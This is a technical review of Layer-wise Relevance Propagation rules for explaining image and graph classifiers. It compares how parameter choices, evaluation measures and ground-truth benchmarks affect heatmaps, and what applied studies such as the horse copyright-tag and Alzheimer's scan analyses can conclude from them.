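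The adapted alpha-beta rule has the best location score but a worse ranking than the plain rule. Part of the adaptation sharpens the split of relevance at each neuron, so at the chosen setting contributions of 6 and 3 receive 85% and 15% of the positive share instead of two thirds and one third. The relevance then concentrates on a few patches inside the object. With less sharpening, the maps also highlighted surroundings that the network used, and the location score fell. A better location score can therefore mean that a map leaves out evidence the network used.

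In pixel-replacement tests on the convolutional networks, the epsilon rule did best on VGG-16 and the gamma rule on ResNet-50. The VGG-16 result seems to contradict the near-random score that Gibaru and Nyiri measured for LRP-0, but two differences could explain this. *Playing the Network Backward* allows each method's parameters to be tuned, and a large epsilon removes noise that LRP-0 keeps. The two tests also group and replace pixels differently, and summing signed relevance over 16 by 16 patches puts LRP-0 at a particular disadvantage.

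*Always Keep Your Promises* (2025) defines LRP for the elementary operations from which programmers build any network. Users can therefore run LRP on a new architecture without writing rules for each new type of layer, but they still have to choose which LRP rule to use.

### Searching for the best settings

The theory doesn't fix the values of γ, ε and β, so several groups have chosen them by how well they score on a measure. Pahde and colleagues did this for the gamma rule on VGG-13, a slightly smaller relative of VGG-16. They divided its layers into four groups (lower, middle and upper convolutions, and fully connected layers) and tried six values of γ from 0 to 10 in each. This gave 1,296 combinations, or 2,592 counting each with and without rewriting the batch normalisation.

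High values of γ in the lowest layers improved faithfulness, location and simplicity, because they reduced the noise in the maps. γ in those layers also had the most effect on how steady the maps were under small changes to the image, while γ in the fully connected layers had the most effect on class sensitivity. These results support the order of rules in the usual composites, which suppress negative contributions near the pixels and treat the top layers separately. They do not support any single value of γ, because a different combination of values scored best on each measure, and these combinations gave visibly different maps.

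In *EVO-LRP*, Zhang, Santacruz and colleagues (2025) used an evolutionary algorithm, which repeatedly varies the best settings found so far, to tune one rule parameter for every layer of VGG-16 on 64 photographs. Tuning the alpha-beta rule for faithfulness produced maps that covered broad regions, while tuning it for sparseness, meaning few strong pixels, produced maps that traced the edges of objects in sharp red and blue. The edges became prominent because the researchers had tuned for sparseness, so the sparse maps alone do not show that the network relies on edges.

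Zhang and colleagues then judged the tuned rules by the same measures they had used for tuning. This circular comparison shows that the algorithm can raise the score, but not whether a higher score means a better explanation. They also call their faithfulness figures correlations, but some are greater than 1, which is impossible for a correlation.

*For Those Who Believe in Faithfulness* (2026) optimises the ranking of pixels directly for the insertion and deletion curves, which record the model's score as pixels are added or removed in order of relevance. Some of its maps for VGG-16 still swapped foreground and background. Such a method is useful for deciding which pixels to remove first, but because it is optimised for these curves, its score on them is not independent evidence that the map explains the prediction.

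*Playing the Network Backward* selects settings on 50 photographs and evaluates them on 565 others, so its location scores do not come from fitting the settings to the test images. But the results still depend on which measure is used to select the settings. When they were selected for location, the adapted rule improved on location but did worse on faithfulness. Selecting them for faithfulness instead improved the area under the curve from 7.48 to 6.78 (lower is better), still behind AttnLRP at 6.43.

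### High scores for maps that ignore the class

A program that outlines the main object without access to the classifier would get a perfect location score. It would also do well in many perturbation tests, because blurring the only dog in a photograph lowers the classifier's score for "dog". Gibaru and Nyiri point out that their perturbation measures give high scores to maps that cover the object, and that the highest-scoring rules rank the pixels almost identically for two different classes.

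The results of Pahde and colleagues show how little class sensitivity affects faithfulness. They also ran the class-swap test, with a random class as the alternative. After rewriting, their figures for a uniform z-plus rule and for EpsilonPlus were:

| Network | Faithfulness: z-plus, EpsilonPlus | Similarity between classes: z-plus, EpsilonPlus |
|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | 0.36, 0.39 | 1.00, 0.54 |
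| ResNet-18 | 0.29, 0.30 | 0.97, 0.70 |
| EfficientNet-B0 | 0.27, 0.30 | 1.00, 0.65 |
| DenseNet-121 | 0.31, 0.33 | 0.89, 0.48 |

EpsilonPlus is better on every network by both measures. But on ResNet-18, for example, a rule whose maps hardly depend on the class is only 0.01 behind in faithfulness, so the two rules look nearly equivalent on that measure alone. The difference is easier to detect in photographs with several objects, so the VOC results of Kohlbrenner and colleagues are more informative on this point than their ImageNet results.

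The way a location test scores ties can change which method ranks first. One common test, the pointing game, counts a hit if the most relevant pixel lies on the object. In *Playing the Network Backward*, the best method at this game was KernelSHAP, which assigns one value to each of 80 regions of the photograph. All the pixels in its top region therefore tie for most relevant, and it scores a hit if any of them lies on the object. When the researchers instead drew a single pixel at random from that region, KernelSHAP lost its lead.

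Two reasonable perturbation tests can disagree about which relevance map is better. Suppose a castle photograph shows two towers and a gate. The network gives a score of 0.7 if it detects at least one tower, and adds 0.2 if it detects the gate. One map ranks the left tower highest and another ranks the gate highest. The first test covers the top-ranked part and measures how far the score falls. Covering the left tower changes nothing, because the right one remains, while covering the gate lowers the score from 0.9 to 0.7, so the map that ranks the gate highest does better. The second test keeps only the top-ranked part and covers everything else. The left tower alone gives 0.7 and the gate alone gives 0.2, so the map that ranks the tower highest does better.

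In *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026) prove that such reversals can occur between any two of three established measures. Two of these correspond to removing and keeping the selected parts, and the third compares predicted with actual changes in the score. Shanklin et al. therefore argue that the intended use of the explanation has to justify the choice of measure, which is not a neutral technical step. The removal test is appropriate for finding out whether the network would still recognise the castle if scaffolding covered one tower, but finding out which part is enough for the network to recognise a castle requires the test that keeps the selected parts.

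## Experiments where the correct map is known

Perturbation and location tests on photographs depend on a guess about what a correct map would look like. Some researchers avoid this guess by generating the images, so they know which pixels determine the class. They train a network on these images, explain its predictions with several LRP rules and compare each map with the pixels that determine the class.

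The known map in these experiments is based on how the researchers made the labels, but LRP explains how the network computes its score. The two can differ even if the network makes no mistakes. Suppose the correct score is the sum of two pixels that always have the same value. A network that doubles the first pixel and ignores the second gives the same scores. If both pixels are 3, the benchmark's map gives each a relevance of 3, but the correct map for this network gives 6 to the first and 0 to the second.

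Large training sets and high accuracy reduce this risk but don't remove it. Higgs, Jones and colleagues (2026), in *Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression*, trained a network to forecast the Lorenz-63 system, a set of three equations whose solutions are chaotic. The forecasts were almost perfect (R² = 0.9999). Yet in the regions where the network forecast best, its explanations could differ most from those derived from the equations. Small errors hardly grow in those regions, so a network can forecast well there even if it has learned the wrong relationships.

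### Circles against squares

In *Investigating the fidelity of explainable artificial intelligence methods*, Mamalakis, Barnes and Ebert-Uphoff (2022) generated images of 65 by 65 pixels that contain circular and square frames. Frame pixels are 1 and background pixels are 0. The network has to decide which kind of frame covers more pixels. For the class "squares", each pixel of a square frame contributes +1, each pixel of a circular frame contributes −1, and background pixels contribute 0. The correct map is therefore signed, and an image often contains evidence both for and against the class.

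Their network has three convolutional and three fully connected layers. They trained it on 450,000 images, and it classified over 99% of another 50,000 correctly. In the examples they show, the maps had these correlations with the truth:

| Rule | Correlation with the signed truth |
|---|---|
| LRP-0 in fully connected layers, z-plus in convolutional layers | 0.8 to 0.9 |
| The same, with the flat rule in the lowest layers | about 0.7 |
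| LRP-0 in all layers | 0.5 to 0.6 |
| z-plus in all layers | 0.1 to 0.2 |

The first composite also came out best, and z-plus worst, across many other images.

The z-plus maps show where the frames are, but not which class each one supports, and this lowers their correlation with the true map. In one example, the square frames cover 270 pixels and the circular frame 180. A map that coloured all 450 pixels equally red would have a correlation of 0.19 with the truth. In another example, with 342 circle pixels and 255 square pixels, the same kind of map would reach 0.14. The z-plus maps score about the same. When Mamalakis and colleagues used z-plus to explain the losing class, which had a negative logit, every frame came out blue.

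The task suits the composite, in which LRP-0 determines the signs of the relevance near the output and z-plus spreads that relevance over the frames. Every pixel in a frame has the same true contribution, so the correct map has no fine mixture of positive and negative relevance for z-plus to smooth away. The result is weaker evidence of how well the composite works on tasks where neighbouring pixels have opposite effects.

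The background value of 0 also helped some of the rules. Mamalakis and colleagues subtracted 1 from every pixel, making frame pixels 0 and background pixels −1, and adjusted the first layer's biases to keep the network's predictions the same. LRP-0, z-plus and the first composite then gave no relevance to the inside of the frames and mostly marked the frames' edges. Only the composite with the flat rule, which ignores pixel values, produced the same map as before. A ranking of the rules on images with a black background may therefore not hold after the usual mean subtraction.

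### Questions about one object

Arras, Osman and Samek (2020), in *Ground Truth Evaluation of Neural Network Explanations with CLEVR-XAI*, used a different kind of ground truth. Their 10,000 computer-generated scenes each show 3 to 10 simple objects on a grey surface. The network receives a scene and a question, such as what material the small cyan sphere is made of, and picks one of 28 answers. For 39,761 simple questions, the answer depends on a single object, so the correct map should place its relevance on that object. The ground truth is a mask of the object's pixels, which doesn't distinguish positive from negative relevance.

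They measured two things. Mass accuracy is the share of all relevance that lies inside the mask. Rank accuracy takes as many of the most relevant pixels as the mask contains and counts what fraction of them lie inside it. If the target covers 200 pixels and 150 of the 200 most relevant pixels are on it, the rank accuracy is 0.75. The averages for correctly answered simple questions were:

| Method | Mass accuracy | Rank accuracy |
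|---|---|---|
| z-plus, with zᴮ in the first layer | 0.85 | 0.72 |
| z-plus in all layers | 0.80 | 0.69 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.71 | 0.53 |
| Gradient×Input | 0.43 | 0.31 |

Arras and colleagues tried the epsilon rule with ε = 0.001. It did very poorly when used in all layers. When used only in the last three layers, with the z-plus and zᴮ rules in the layers below, it did as well as the best setting or slightly worse. Using it in every fully connected layer consistently lowered the scores.

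The mass accuracy figures look higher than they would for ordinary relevance because Arras and colleagues combined the colour channels in whichever way gave each method its best score. For mass accuracy, this meant squaring the relevances. If half of the highlighted pixels lie on the target with relevance 3 and the other half lie elsewhere with relevance 1, the target holds 75% of the relevance but 90% of the squared relevance. Squaring also removes the sign, so negative relevance (blue) on the target counts as much as positive relevance (red).

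Arras and colleagues chose the LRP rules on the same simple questions, but the chosen setting also did well on complex questions, which can involve several objects, with a mass accuracy of 0.82 for the narrowest definition of the relevant objects. They also checked the assumption behind the mask with questions about colour, since only the object can reveal its colour. The scores hardly changed, at 0.87 and 0.73, but the composite now equalled z-plus. The masks still leave out shadows, which the network could use to recognise a shape.

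The good result for z-plus seems to contradict Sixt and colleagues, who found that its maps barely depend on the explained class. Arras and colleagues suggest that this problem may become dominant only in networks with many more layers than their 12. But their experiment doesn't test for it, because they explained only the network's answer to each question and never compared that map with the map for another answer.

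Another possible explanation is that the network combines the question with the image features after the fourth convolutional layer, so a different question changes the activations in all the later layers. If a question about the sphere switches off the neurons that respond to the cube, z-plus sends no relevance through them, even if the relevance no longer depends on which answer it started from. An ordinary image classifier makes no such selection, because its activations are the same whichever class we explain. The CLEVR-XAI result therefore shows that z-plus can follow a selection already made in the activations, but not that it can follow one made only at the output.

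### Pixels that help without being related to the class

The previous two benchmarks treat the background as uninformative. But in a photograph, the background may help the network even if it has nothing to do with the class. For example, it may show how bright the light was, so that the network can correct the brightness of the object. Statisticians call such an input a suppressor variable.

Suppose pixel x₁ contains a class signal of 1 plus the effect of the lighting, and x₂ contains only the lighting. The score x₁ − x₂ removes the lighting and recovers the signal. The maps depend on the lighting as follows:

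| Lighting | Pixels x₁, x₂ | LRP-0 | α = 2, β = 1 | z-plus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| +5 | 6, 5 | 6, −5 | 2, −1 | 1, 0 |
| −5 | −4, −5 | −4, 5 | −1, 2 | 0, 1 |

The score is 1 in both cases. The z-plus rule gives the suppressor x₂ no relevance in bright light and all of it in dim light. LRP-0 and the alpha-beta rule with α = 2 and β = 1 always give x₂ some relevance, and its sign depends on the lighting.

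Wilming, Budding and colleagues (2021), in *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables*, tested LRP on images of 8 by 8 pixels. They put the class signal in the upper left and lower left corners, and a disturbance unrelated to the class in the upper left and upper right. A linear classifier can use the upper right corner to remove the disturbance from the upper left. LRP-0 and the rule with α = 2 and β = 1 both marked the upper right corner about as strongly as the upper left. Wilming and colleagues count this as an error because they require an important pixel to have a statistical relationship with the class.

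By that standard both rules fail, but the network does use the upper right corner. In the two-pixel example with bright light, setting x₂ to 0 would raise the score from 1 to 6. A map that left x₂ white would explain the network less well but show more accurately where the class signal is. This distinction matters most when people use maps to learn about the world. If a classifier of brain scans uses a region only to remove noise, a doctor who sees that region highlighted may wrongly conclude that the disease affects it.

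PatternNet and PatternAttribution, two methods that estimate from the training data how a neuron's inputs vary with its output, largely avoided the suppressors. However, their maps for single images closely resembled their average maps and barely reflected the images themselves. *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables*, a 2023 analysis of a similar two-variable problem, reaches the related conclusion that readers need to know how the data are distributed to interpret a map.

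Clark, Wilming and Haufe (2023), in *XAI-TRIS*, extended the test to nonlinear networks. They placed T-shaped and L-shaped figures on backgrounds of white noise, smoothed noise or photographs. Smoothing makes neighbouring pixels similar, so a background pixel next to a figure can help the network remove noise from the figure. In most cases the 16 methods they tested, including LRP, assigned more importance to irrelevant pixels when the noise was smooth. For randomly placed figures on smooth noise, nearly all of the methods did worse than a simple edge filter that doesn't use the network. Clark and colleagues caution that the figures in this task stood out unusually clearly.

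Clark and colleagues ran LRP with Captum's default settings, so their result concerns the epsilon rule, not LRP in general. They also found that two networks with similar accuracy could produce very different maps. This could mean that the explanation methods are unreliable or that the networks used different pixels. They acknowledge that a network may rely on only some of the informative pixels.

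### Why the rankings differ

Two recent studies compare the rules on data other than images. In *Graph neural network explanations reveal a topological signature of disease-associated hubs* (2026), Higgins, Laponogov and colleagues trained networks on graphs of 8 to 12 connected nodes, where they knew which nodes determined the class. In the three tasks where several nodes carried the signal, epsilon and gamma put about 93% to 98% of the relevance on those nodes, while alpha-beta and z-plus put 55% to 67% there. In two of these tasks, 5 of the 12 nodes carried the signal, so a uniform map would score 42%. The size of the gap between the rules is uncertain, because epsilon scored only 72% and 77% on those two tasks in another experiment in the paper. When a single node carried the signal, every rule put only 17% to 23% of the relevance on it.

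In the Lorenz-63 study, Higgs and colleagues derived a reference map for LRP from the equations by multiplying each variable by the derivative of the forecast with respect to that variable. Gradient×Input uses the same formula, so the reference favours rules close to that method. The epsilon and gamma maps correlated with Gradient×Input at 0.95, and the z-plus maps at 0.68. Higgs and colleagues used gamma and z-plus in only one layer and epsilon in the others, so the gamma and z-plus correlations don't describe either rule on its own.

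An earlier climate benchmark from the group of Mamalakis and colleagues, *Neural Network Attribution Methods for Problems in Geoscience* (2021), found LRP-0 among the best methods and reported problems with z-plus. Together, the benchmarks give this picture:

| Benchmark | Network | Truth | LRP-0 or epsilon | z-plus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Climate, 2021 | Fully connected | Signed | Among the best | Problems |
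| Lorenz-63 | Three hidden layers | Signed | Close to the reference | Less close |
| Graphs, several signal nodes | Three graph layers | Unsigned | 0.93 to 0.98 | 0.55 to 0.67 |
| Circles and squares | Six layers | Signed | 0.5 to 0.6 | 0.1 to 0.2 |
| CLEVR-XAI | 12 layers | Unsigned | Very poor | 0.80 to 0.85 |

The scores use different measures, so only the order within each row is comparable. The z-plus rule clearly scores worse when the correct map is signed. If Mamalakis and colleagues had scored the maps against an unsigned mask of all the frames, an evenly red map would have scored perfectly.

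But signs can't fully explain the difference, because the epsilon rule also won on the graph benchmark, where the ground truth is unsigned. Depth probably explains part of it. The graph networks have only three graph layers, so their gradients should be much less noisy than those of the CLEVR-XAI network. Mamalakis and colleagues saw a similar effect when they trained a network almost twice as deep as their first. It counted atmospheric rivers, which are long bands of water vapour, on weather maps. The LRP-0 maps became too noisy to read, while the composite still marked the rivers. This task had no known correct map, so the results could only be compared by eye.

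The number of objects also matters, but its effect depends on the network. Several objects are a problem for z-plus when they support different classes and the network responds to all of them, as with the circles and squares. They are less of a problem when the network is answering a question about only one of them.

Only the composite that uses LRP-0 or epsilon near the output and z-plus in the lower layers did well on both image benchmarks that tested it. None of the image benchmarks included the gamma rule. Gamma's good results on graphs and the Lorenz-63 system come from shallow networks in which LRP-0 or epsilon also works well, so they give little evidence about how well gamma works in the convolutional layers of VGG-16.

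## Applied studies and what the choice of rule lets them conclude

In applied work nobody knows the correct map, and researchers often draw conclusions from maps made with a single setting, which varies a good deal between fields. Hägele, Seegerer and colleagues (*Resolving challenges in deep learning-based analyses of histopathological images using explanation methods*, 2020) trained GoogLeNet networks to recognise tumour tissue in microscope images of three cancers. Klingenberg, Stark and colleagues (*Higher performance for women than men in MRI-based Alzheimer’s disease detection*, 2023) trained a network with four convolutional and two fully connected layers on brain scans and investigated why it diagnosed women more accurately. Jang, McCormack and Tong (*Noise-trained deep neural networks effectively predict human vision and its neural responses*, 2021) compared the regions that VGG-19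 uses to recognise objects in noisy pictures with those that people mark. Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (*Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn*, 2019) examined two photograph classifiers and several networks that play Atari video games.

| Task | Near the output | Lower layers | First layer | Negative relevance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tumour tissue | Epsilon, ε = 1 | z-plus | z-plus | Shown, but not tested |
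| Alzheimer's disease | z-plus | z-plus | z-plus | None |
| Objects in noise | LRP-0, then ε = 0.25 | γ = 0.05 | zᴮ | Set to zero |
| Photographs, CaffeNet | α = 2, β = 1 | α = 2, β = 1 | α = 2, β = 1 | Shown |
| Photographs, Fisher vectors | LRP-0 | Epsilon | Flat | Shown |
| Atari games | z-plus | z-plus | w² | None |

Klingenberg and colleagues write the alpha-beta rule with the weights 1 + β and −β, so their β = 0 is the z-plus rule. Böhle and colleagues (2019) had earlier looked at several values of β with the same network design. According to Klingenberg and colleagues, higher values only made the maps sparser.

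The constants can affect a conclusion even when the rules are standard. Hägele and colleagues assembled maps of large tissue areas from small patches and divided them all by a common maximum, so that readers could compare the evidence in different patches. But the epsilon rule with ε = 1 reduces the relevance of uncertain patches by a larger proportion than that of confident ones. If two patches have cancer logits of 9 and 1 and the last layer has no bias, that layer passes back relevance of 8.1 and 0.5, which changes the ratio between the patches from 9 to 1 to about 16 to 1.

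Jang and colleagues followed Montavon's layered scheme, but with a gamma of 0.05 instead of the 0.25 in the VGG-16 tutorial. For the three-input neuron with relevance 2, the lower gamma gives input relevances of 5.14, 2.57 and −5.71, which are much closer to the LRP-0 values than those from the tutorial's setting.

### Reliance on a region

Studies most often conclude from a map that the network relies on the highlighted region. The best-known example comes from the horse photographs in the Pascal VOC collection. Lapuschkin and colleagues compared two classifiers. One is an older type based on Fisher vectors, which describes small patches by the directions of their edges, summarises these descriptions in a long list of numbers, and takes a weighted sum of the list. The other is CaffeNet, pretrained on the much larger ImageNet collection. Both found horses about equally well, with an average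 precision of 80% and 82%.

For some horse photographs, the Fisher vector map put most of the relevance on the lower left corner, where there was a copyright tag. The CaffeNet map marked the horse and rider. Lapuschkin and colleagues then searched the collection and found such tags on about a fifth of the horse photographs. Researchers had used the benchmark for years without noticing them.

They confirmed the finding by editing images. When they removed the tag from a horse photograph, the Fisher vector classifier no longer recognised the horse, and the relevance in that corner disappeared while the rest of the map stayed the same. CaffeNet's prediction hardly changed. They also placed a sports car on a green meadow. The Fisher vector classifier correctly found no horse, but when they added the tag, it reported one.

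The edits do not depend on any LRP rule, so the conclusion about the tag would stand even if the map were poor. The contrast between the two maps is weaker evidence, because they come from different rules. The flat rule spreads the relevance of each patch description evenly over the patch, which makes the Fisher vector maps coarse. This also affects the study's comparison of average positive relevance outside and inside the object's bounding box. If a patch lies half inside the box, half of its relevance counts as background, regardless of where the informative edges are. The Fisher vector classifier did depend more on background by this measure, but the rule probably accounts for part of the difference.

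CaffeNet had also learned a shortcut, although its maps looked sensible. It accepts only square images, so Lapuschkin and colleagues had filled the borders of other photographs by repeating the outermost pixels. For aeroplanes, this usually produced plain blue strips, which the network had learned to use. The researchers had not noticed this when they looked at maps for all 20 classes. Changing how they filled the borders strongly affected the network's output.

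They found this shortcut with Spectral Relevance Analysis (SpRAy). This method shrinks many relevance maps to a common size, links each map to the most similar ones, and looks for well-separated groups. It found four groups among the Fisher vector classifier's horse maps: horses with riders, tags on upright photographs, tags on wide photographs, and hurdles with other signs of a riding competition. A person then has to judge which groups represent a shortcut.

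### Searching for shortcuts in a whole data set

SpRAy works less well when the shortcut is subtle or almost always present. Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, tested it on ResNet-18 networks with known shortcuts. In one data set of 1,000 faces, every picture had a watermark, which was bold on 98% of the smiling faces and faint on 98% of the others. The network recognised smiles with 94% accuracy on validation images with the same pattern, but with only 51% accuracy, about the same as guessing, on test images where bold and faint watermarks were equally common in both classes. This drop showed, before anyone looked at a map, that the network relied on the watermark.

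Delzer and Bender used SpRAy to find the ten unsmiling faces with a bold watermark. It returned a group of 30, of which only six were correct, even though maps of single faces showed strong relevance on the watermark. In another data set, hair colour was correlated with gender, but the maps formed groups by background colour. In a set of tissue images, a black bar on a few pictures stood out so much that SpRAy missed the intended shortcut, the colour cast of each hospital's images. The groups were reliable only for a synthetic data set where the shortcut was background brightness.

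Delzer and Bender also had to try many settings, of which the most important was the network layer they took the relevances from. Automatic grouping almost never worked, so they usually drew the groups by hand on a plot. They doubt that someone who did not already know the shortcut could have found the same groups. Failing to find a shortcut this way is therefore weak evidence that the network has none. If a search does suggest one, the researcher still needs to test it by editing, as with the padding.

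### Evidence against a class

Some studies go further and interpret a region as evidence against the class. A uniform z-plus map cannot support this for a positive score because it contains no negative relevance. Klingenberg and colleagues chose the rule for that reason. Early Alzheimer's disease can affect small areas, and they were concerned that negative relevance from the surrounding healthy tissue would mask the positive relevance. The rule suits a search for signs of disease, but its maps cannot support a claim that a scan contained no signs of health.

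The same limitation affects a conclusion about video pinball. Lapuschkin and colleagues report that the network ignores the flippers, citing maps that show no relevance there. But they used z-plus in the hidden layers, and that rule also gives no relevance to a feature that only lowers the predicted score. Their observation of the game is better evidence, since the network never used the flippers and instead moved the ball by nudging the table just gently enough to avoid the tilt penalty. A direct test would be to erase the flippers from the picture and check whether the predicted scores change.

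With α = 2 and β = 1, a map does contain negative relevance, but β largely determines how much. The stability that Böhle and colleagues found across values of β therefore supports conclusions about the general location of the relevance, but not about the amount of opposing evidence. Under LRP-0 or a small epsilon, the amount of negative relevance depends on the network's contributions, but in a deep network the negative pixels are scattered among positive ones. To make a claim about a street sign, a researcher has to add up the relevance inside its outline, and should check whether the total stays positive or negative when the outline is shifted slightly.

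The composite that Hägele and colleagues used is better suited to the question because its epsilon rule in the last layer keeps the sign of each feature's contribution to the logit. Features that raised the logit get positive relevance and those that lowered it get negative relevance, which the z-plus rule then traces down to the tissue. Hägele and colleagues describe blue areas as evidence against cancer. That reading also fits a patch with a negative cancer logit, where a uniform z-plus rule could produce no red at all.

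Hägele and colleagues tested only positive relevance, shown in red. A pathologist labelled several thousand cells, and the researchers found that cancer cells had more positive relevance than the other structures in all three cancers. They set all negative relevance, shown in blue, to zero for this test, so misplaced negative relevance would not have affected the score.

Setting negative relevance to zero, as Jang and colleagues did before comparing their maps with regions that people had marked, can also distort which regions appear to raise the score. Suppose one region has pixel relevances of +5 and −6, and another has +2 and +2. Removing the negative values changes their totals from −1 and 4 to 5 and 4, so the region that lowered the score on balance now ranks first. Jang and colleagues also blurred their maps slightly to match the thickness of the marks, which people had drawn with a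 mouse. The order of these two steps matters because neighbouring positive and negative pixels can cancel only if the blurring comes first.

Even a reliable map of one logit can omit evidence that affected the decision. The Alzheimer's network has one output for "Alzheimer's" and one for "healthy", and the softmax probability depends on the difference between the two logits. If a brain region adds 4 to the "healthy" logit and nothing to the "Alzheimer's" logit, it makes an Alzheimer's diagnosis less likely, but it is white in a map of the "Alzheimer's" logit under both LRP-0 and z-plus. To include such evidence, one can subtract the weights of the "healthy" neuron from those of the "Alzheimer's" neuron and explain the result as a single output. The region then contributes −4, and LRP-0 gives it negative relevance.

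### Different evidence for classes and groups

Researchers also compare maps to see whether a network uses different evidence for two classes. This comparison is unreliable with a uniform z-plus rule or with α = 2 and β = 1, because in the networks tested these rules produce nearly the same map whichever class is explained. For example, the CaffeNet map of the horse and rider used α = 2 and β = 1 in every layer, and the photograph belongs to both the "horse" and "person" classes. Without a second map for "person", we cannot tell whether the relevance on the rider is related to the class "horse".

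The Atari networks estimate the long-term score for each possible move, and Lapuschkin and colleagues explained the output for the move with the highest estimate. These estimates usually differ very little, because a single move rarely matters while the ball is far away. A map of one estimate therefore mostly shows what the network uses to predict its future score. The choice to move left instead of right depends on the small difference between two outputs, and z-plus is poorly suited to explaining that difference.

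Comparing groups of images for the same class is less difficult, because the images produce different activations and z-plus maps can reflect those differences. However, z-plus can still hide differences in the evidence against the class. Suppose that in a woman's scan, the hippocampus contributes +6 to the "Alzheimer's" output and the cortex −1, while in a man's scan they contribute +6 and −4. The outputs are then 5 and 2. Z-plus assigns all the relevance to the hippocampus in both scans, 5 for the woman and 2 for the man. The maps therefore differ only in strength and don't show that the difference comes from the cortex.

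Klingenberg and colleagues found a pattern that would fit such a case, though other explanations are possible. Their network had a balanced accuracy of 88% for women and 79% for men, averaged over 50 training runs, although they had matched the groups for size and age. The average maps showed no clear difference between the sexes, but relevance per unit of volume was higher for women in every region they examined. They attribute this to higher network outputs for women, since a larger output leaves more relevance to distribute. Similar average maps do not show that the network used the same opposing evidence for both sexes.

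They also report that the relevance of each region varied more among men than among women, by 10% to 30%. This could have the same cause. If the model's outputs for three men are 2, 5 and 8, and the hippocampus always receives a tenth of the relevance, its relevance is 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8, which varies by a factor of four even though its share is constant. Dividing each map by its total relevance would show whether the shares vary as well.

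Lapuschkin and colleagues made this correction when they studied networks learning Breakout, in which a player uses a paddle to bounce a ball against a wall of bricks. They divided the average relevance on each object by the average over the whole picture, and used the z-plus rule and the same 1,000 game situations at every stage of training. Relevance rose first on the ball, then on the paddle, and later on the tunnels that the network had learned to dig through the wall. Since neither the rule nor the pictures changed, the trend must come from the networks, although z-plus shows only positive relevance.

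Jang and colleagues also used one rule for both of their networks, one trained only on clear pictures and the other on both clear and noisy pictures. In light noise, both networks' maps resembled the regions that people had marked. In heavy noise, only the noise-trained network's maps did. But every map was computed for the correct class, even when the network had predicted another. The network trained only on clear pictures often failed in heavy noise, so its maps there do not show what led to its wrong answers. Explaining those errors would require maps for the classes it predicted.

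### What the network uses and what the disease does

A heatmap that highlights the copyright tag correctly explains the classifier but provides no information about horses. In medical studies, readers can easily mistake an explanation of the classifier for a finding about the disease, because the highlighted regions often make medical sense. In the Alzheimer's maps, the entorhinal area, the hippocampus and the amygdala had the most relevance per unit of volume, and the motor cortex, which the disease reaches late, had some of the least. This agreement with medical knowledge makes it more plausible that the network uses signs of the disease, but it would be circular to use the same maps as new evidence about where the disease occurs.

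A relevance map also shows where a feature is but not what it is. Delzer and Bender used tissue images from two hospitals, one with pinker images and the other with more purple ones. When nearly all the cancer images came from one hospital, the network reached 99% accuracy on validation images but only 55% on a balanced test set. The colour and the signs of cancer are in the same pixels, so relevance on the cells could reflect either. Likewise, Hägele and colleagues found relevance on cell nuclei, which shows that their networks used the nuclei, but not whether they used shape, texture or stain.

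Errors can also enter after the backward pass. Klingenberg and colleagues used a standard brain atlas to assign relevance to named regions, and one man's map had unusually high relevance in the cingulate gyrus. The relevance was actually at the edge of his ventricles, fluid-filled spaces that the disease enlarges. In his brain, they extended into the area the atlas labels as cingulate gyrus. The LRP map was sensible, but a table of relevance by region would have led to the wrong anatomical conclusion.

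Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, separate relevance from causal effects for similar reasons. A causal claim is about what would happen if someone changed a feature in the world, and an attribution supports it only under further assumptions about how the data arose. Editing a scan can show that the network responds to the hippocampus, but not whether damage to the hippocampus causes a symptom in patients. A pixel that the network uses only to remove noise, such as the suppressors in the benchmark of Wilming and colleagues, would pass the editing test despite having no relationship to the disease.

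### Choosing a rule after seeing the maps

A researcher who tries several rules and keeps the most convincing map is more likely to end up with one that confirms what they already believed. In the horse example, they would choose the rule whose map lies most neatly on the horse. Choosing by a location score would have the same effect.

Trying more settings also raises the chance that at least one map highlights the expected region for reasons unrelated to the claim. Suppose this chance is 20% for a single map. If someone tries five settings and the results are independent, it rises to 1 − 0.8⁵, or 67%. Maps from one network are not independent, so the true figure would be lower, but still above the 20% that a reader would assume from seeing a single map.

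The LRP rule that gives a person the clearest map of one photograph may not be the best for searching a data set. Delzer and Bender tried several LRP configurations for SpRAy and found that easily readable maps of faces often failed to separate the groups, while less attractive maps of the synthetic images often worked very well. Separation seemed to depend on maps resembling others in their own group and differing from those in other groups.

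Researchers who choose a rule by a quantitative measure instead of by eye still have to choose the measure. In the experiments of Pahde and colleagues, the best combination of gamma values differed from measure to measure. Sarpong and Commey cite work by Tomsett and colleagues in which the method ranked highest by one faithfulness measure was often ranked last by another. A researcher who picks the measure after seeing the results can therefore justify almost any of the usual rules. Sarpong and Commey recommend using several measures and reporting where they disagree.

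It is better to choose the rule on a problem with a known answer. Sarpong and Commey describe such a test, by Bastings and colleagues, for text classifiers. The researcher inserts a shortcut into the training data, verifies that the trained model uses it, and checks whether the explanation method ranks it near the top. For photographs, the shortcut could be a watermark like the one on the smiling faces. Success with a watermark does not show that the rule also works for shortcuts that spread over the whole image, such as a colour cast, so the planted shortcut should resemble the kind of feature the study is about.

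### When two rules disagree

Explanation methods often give different results. Sarpong and Commey report that when Krishna and colleagues compared six methods on four tasks, the median rank correlation between two explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5. Sarpong and Commey conclude that when two methods make different assumptions, their explanations differ because of those assumptions, not the model.

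All the LRP rules start from the same contributions. In a ReLU network with no negative contributions and no biases, LRP-0, gamma and z-plus give the same map. The more strongly positive and negative contributions cancel, the more the maps can differ. Disagreement between these rules therefore depends partly on the network, and someone who knows the algebra can use it to learn about the network.

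Suppose the castle photograph has two maps, one from z-plus in every layer and one from a composite with LRP-0 in the fully connected layers and z-plus below. If the street sign is white in the first map and blue in the second, the sign excited features that counted against "castle" in the upper layers. If it is red in the first and almost white in the second, it probably excited both supporting and opposing features, whose effects cancelled. Neither map alone would distinguish these cases from a sign that the network ignored or used as support.

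Agreement between two LRP maps is less informative than it may seem, since both use the same network activations and, here, the same rule for the convolutional layers. Both maps can show the outline of the castle because the lower layers respond to its edges, regardless of how the upper layers use them.

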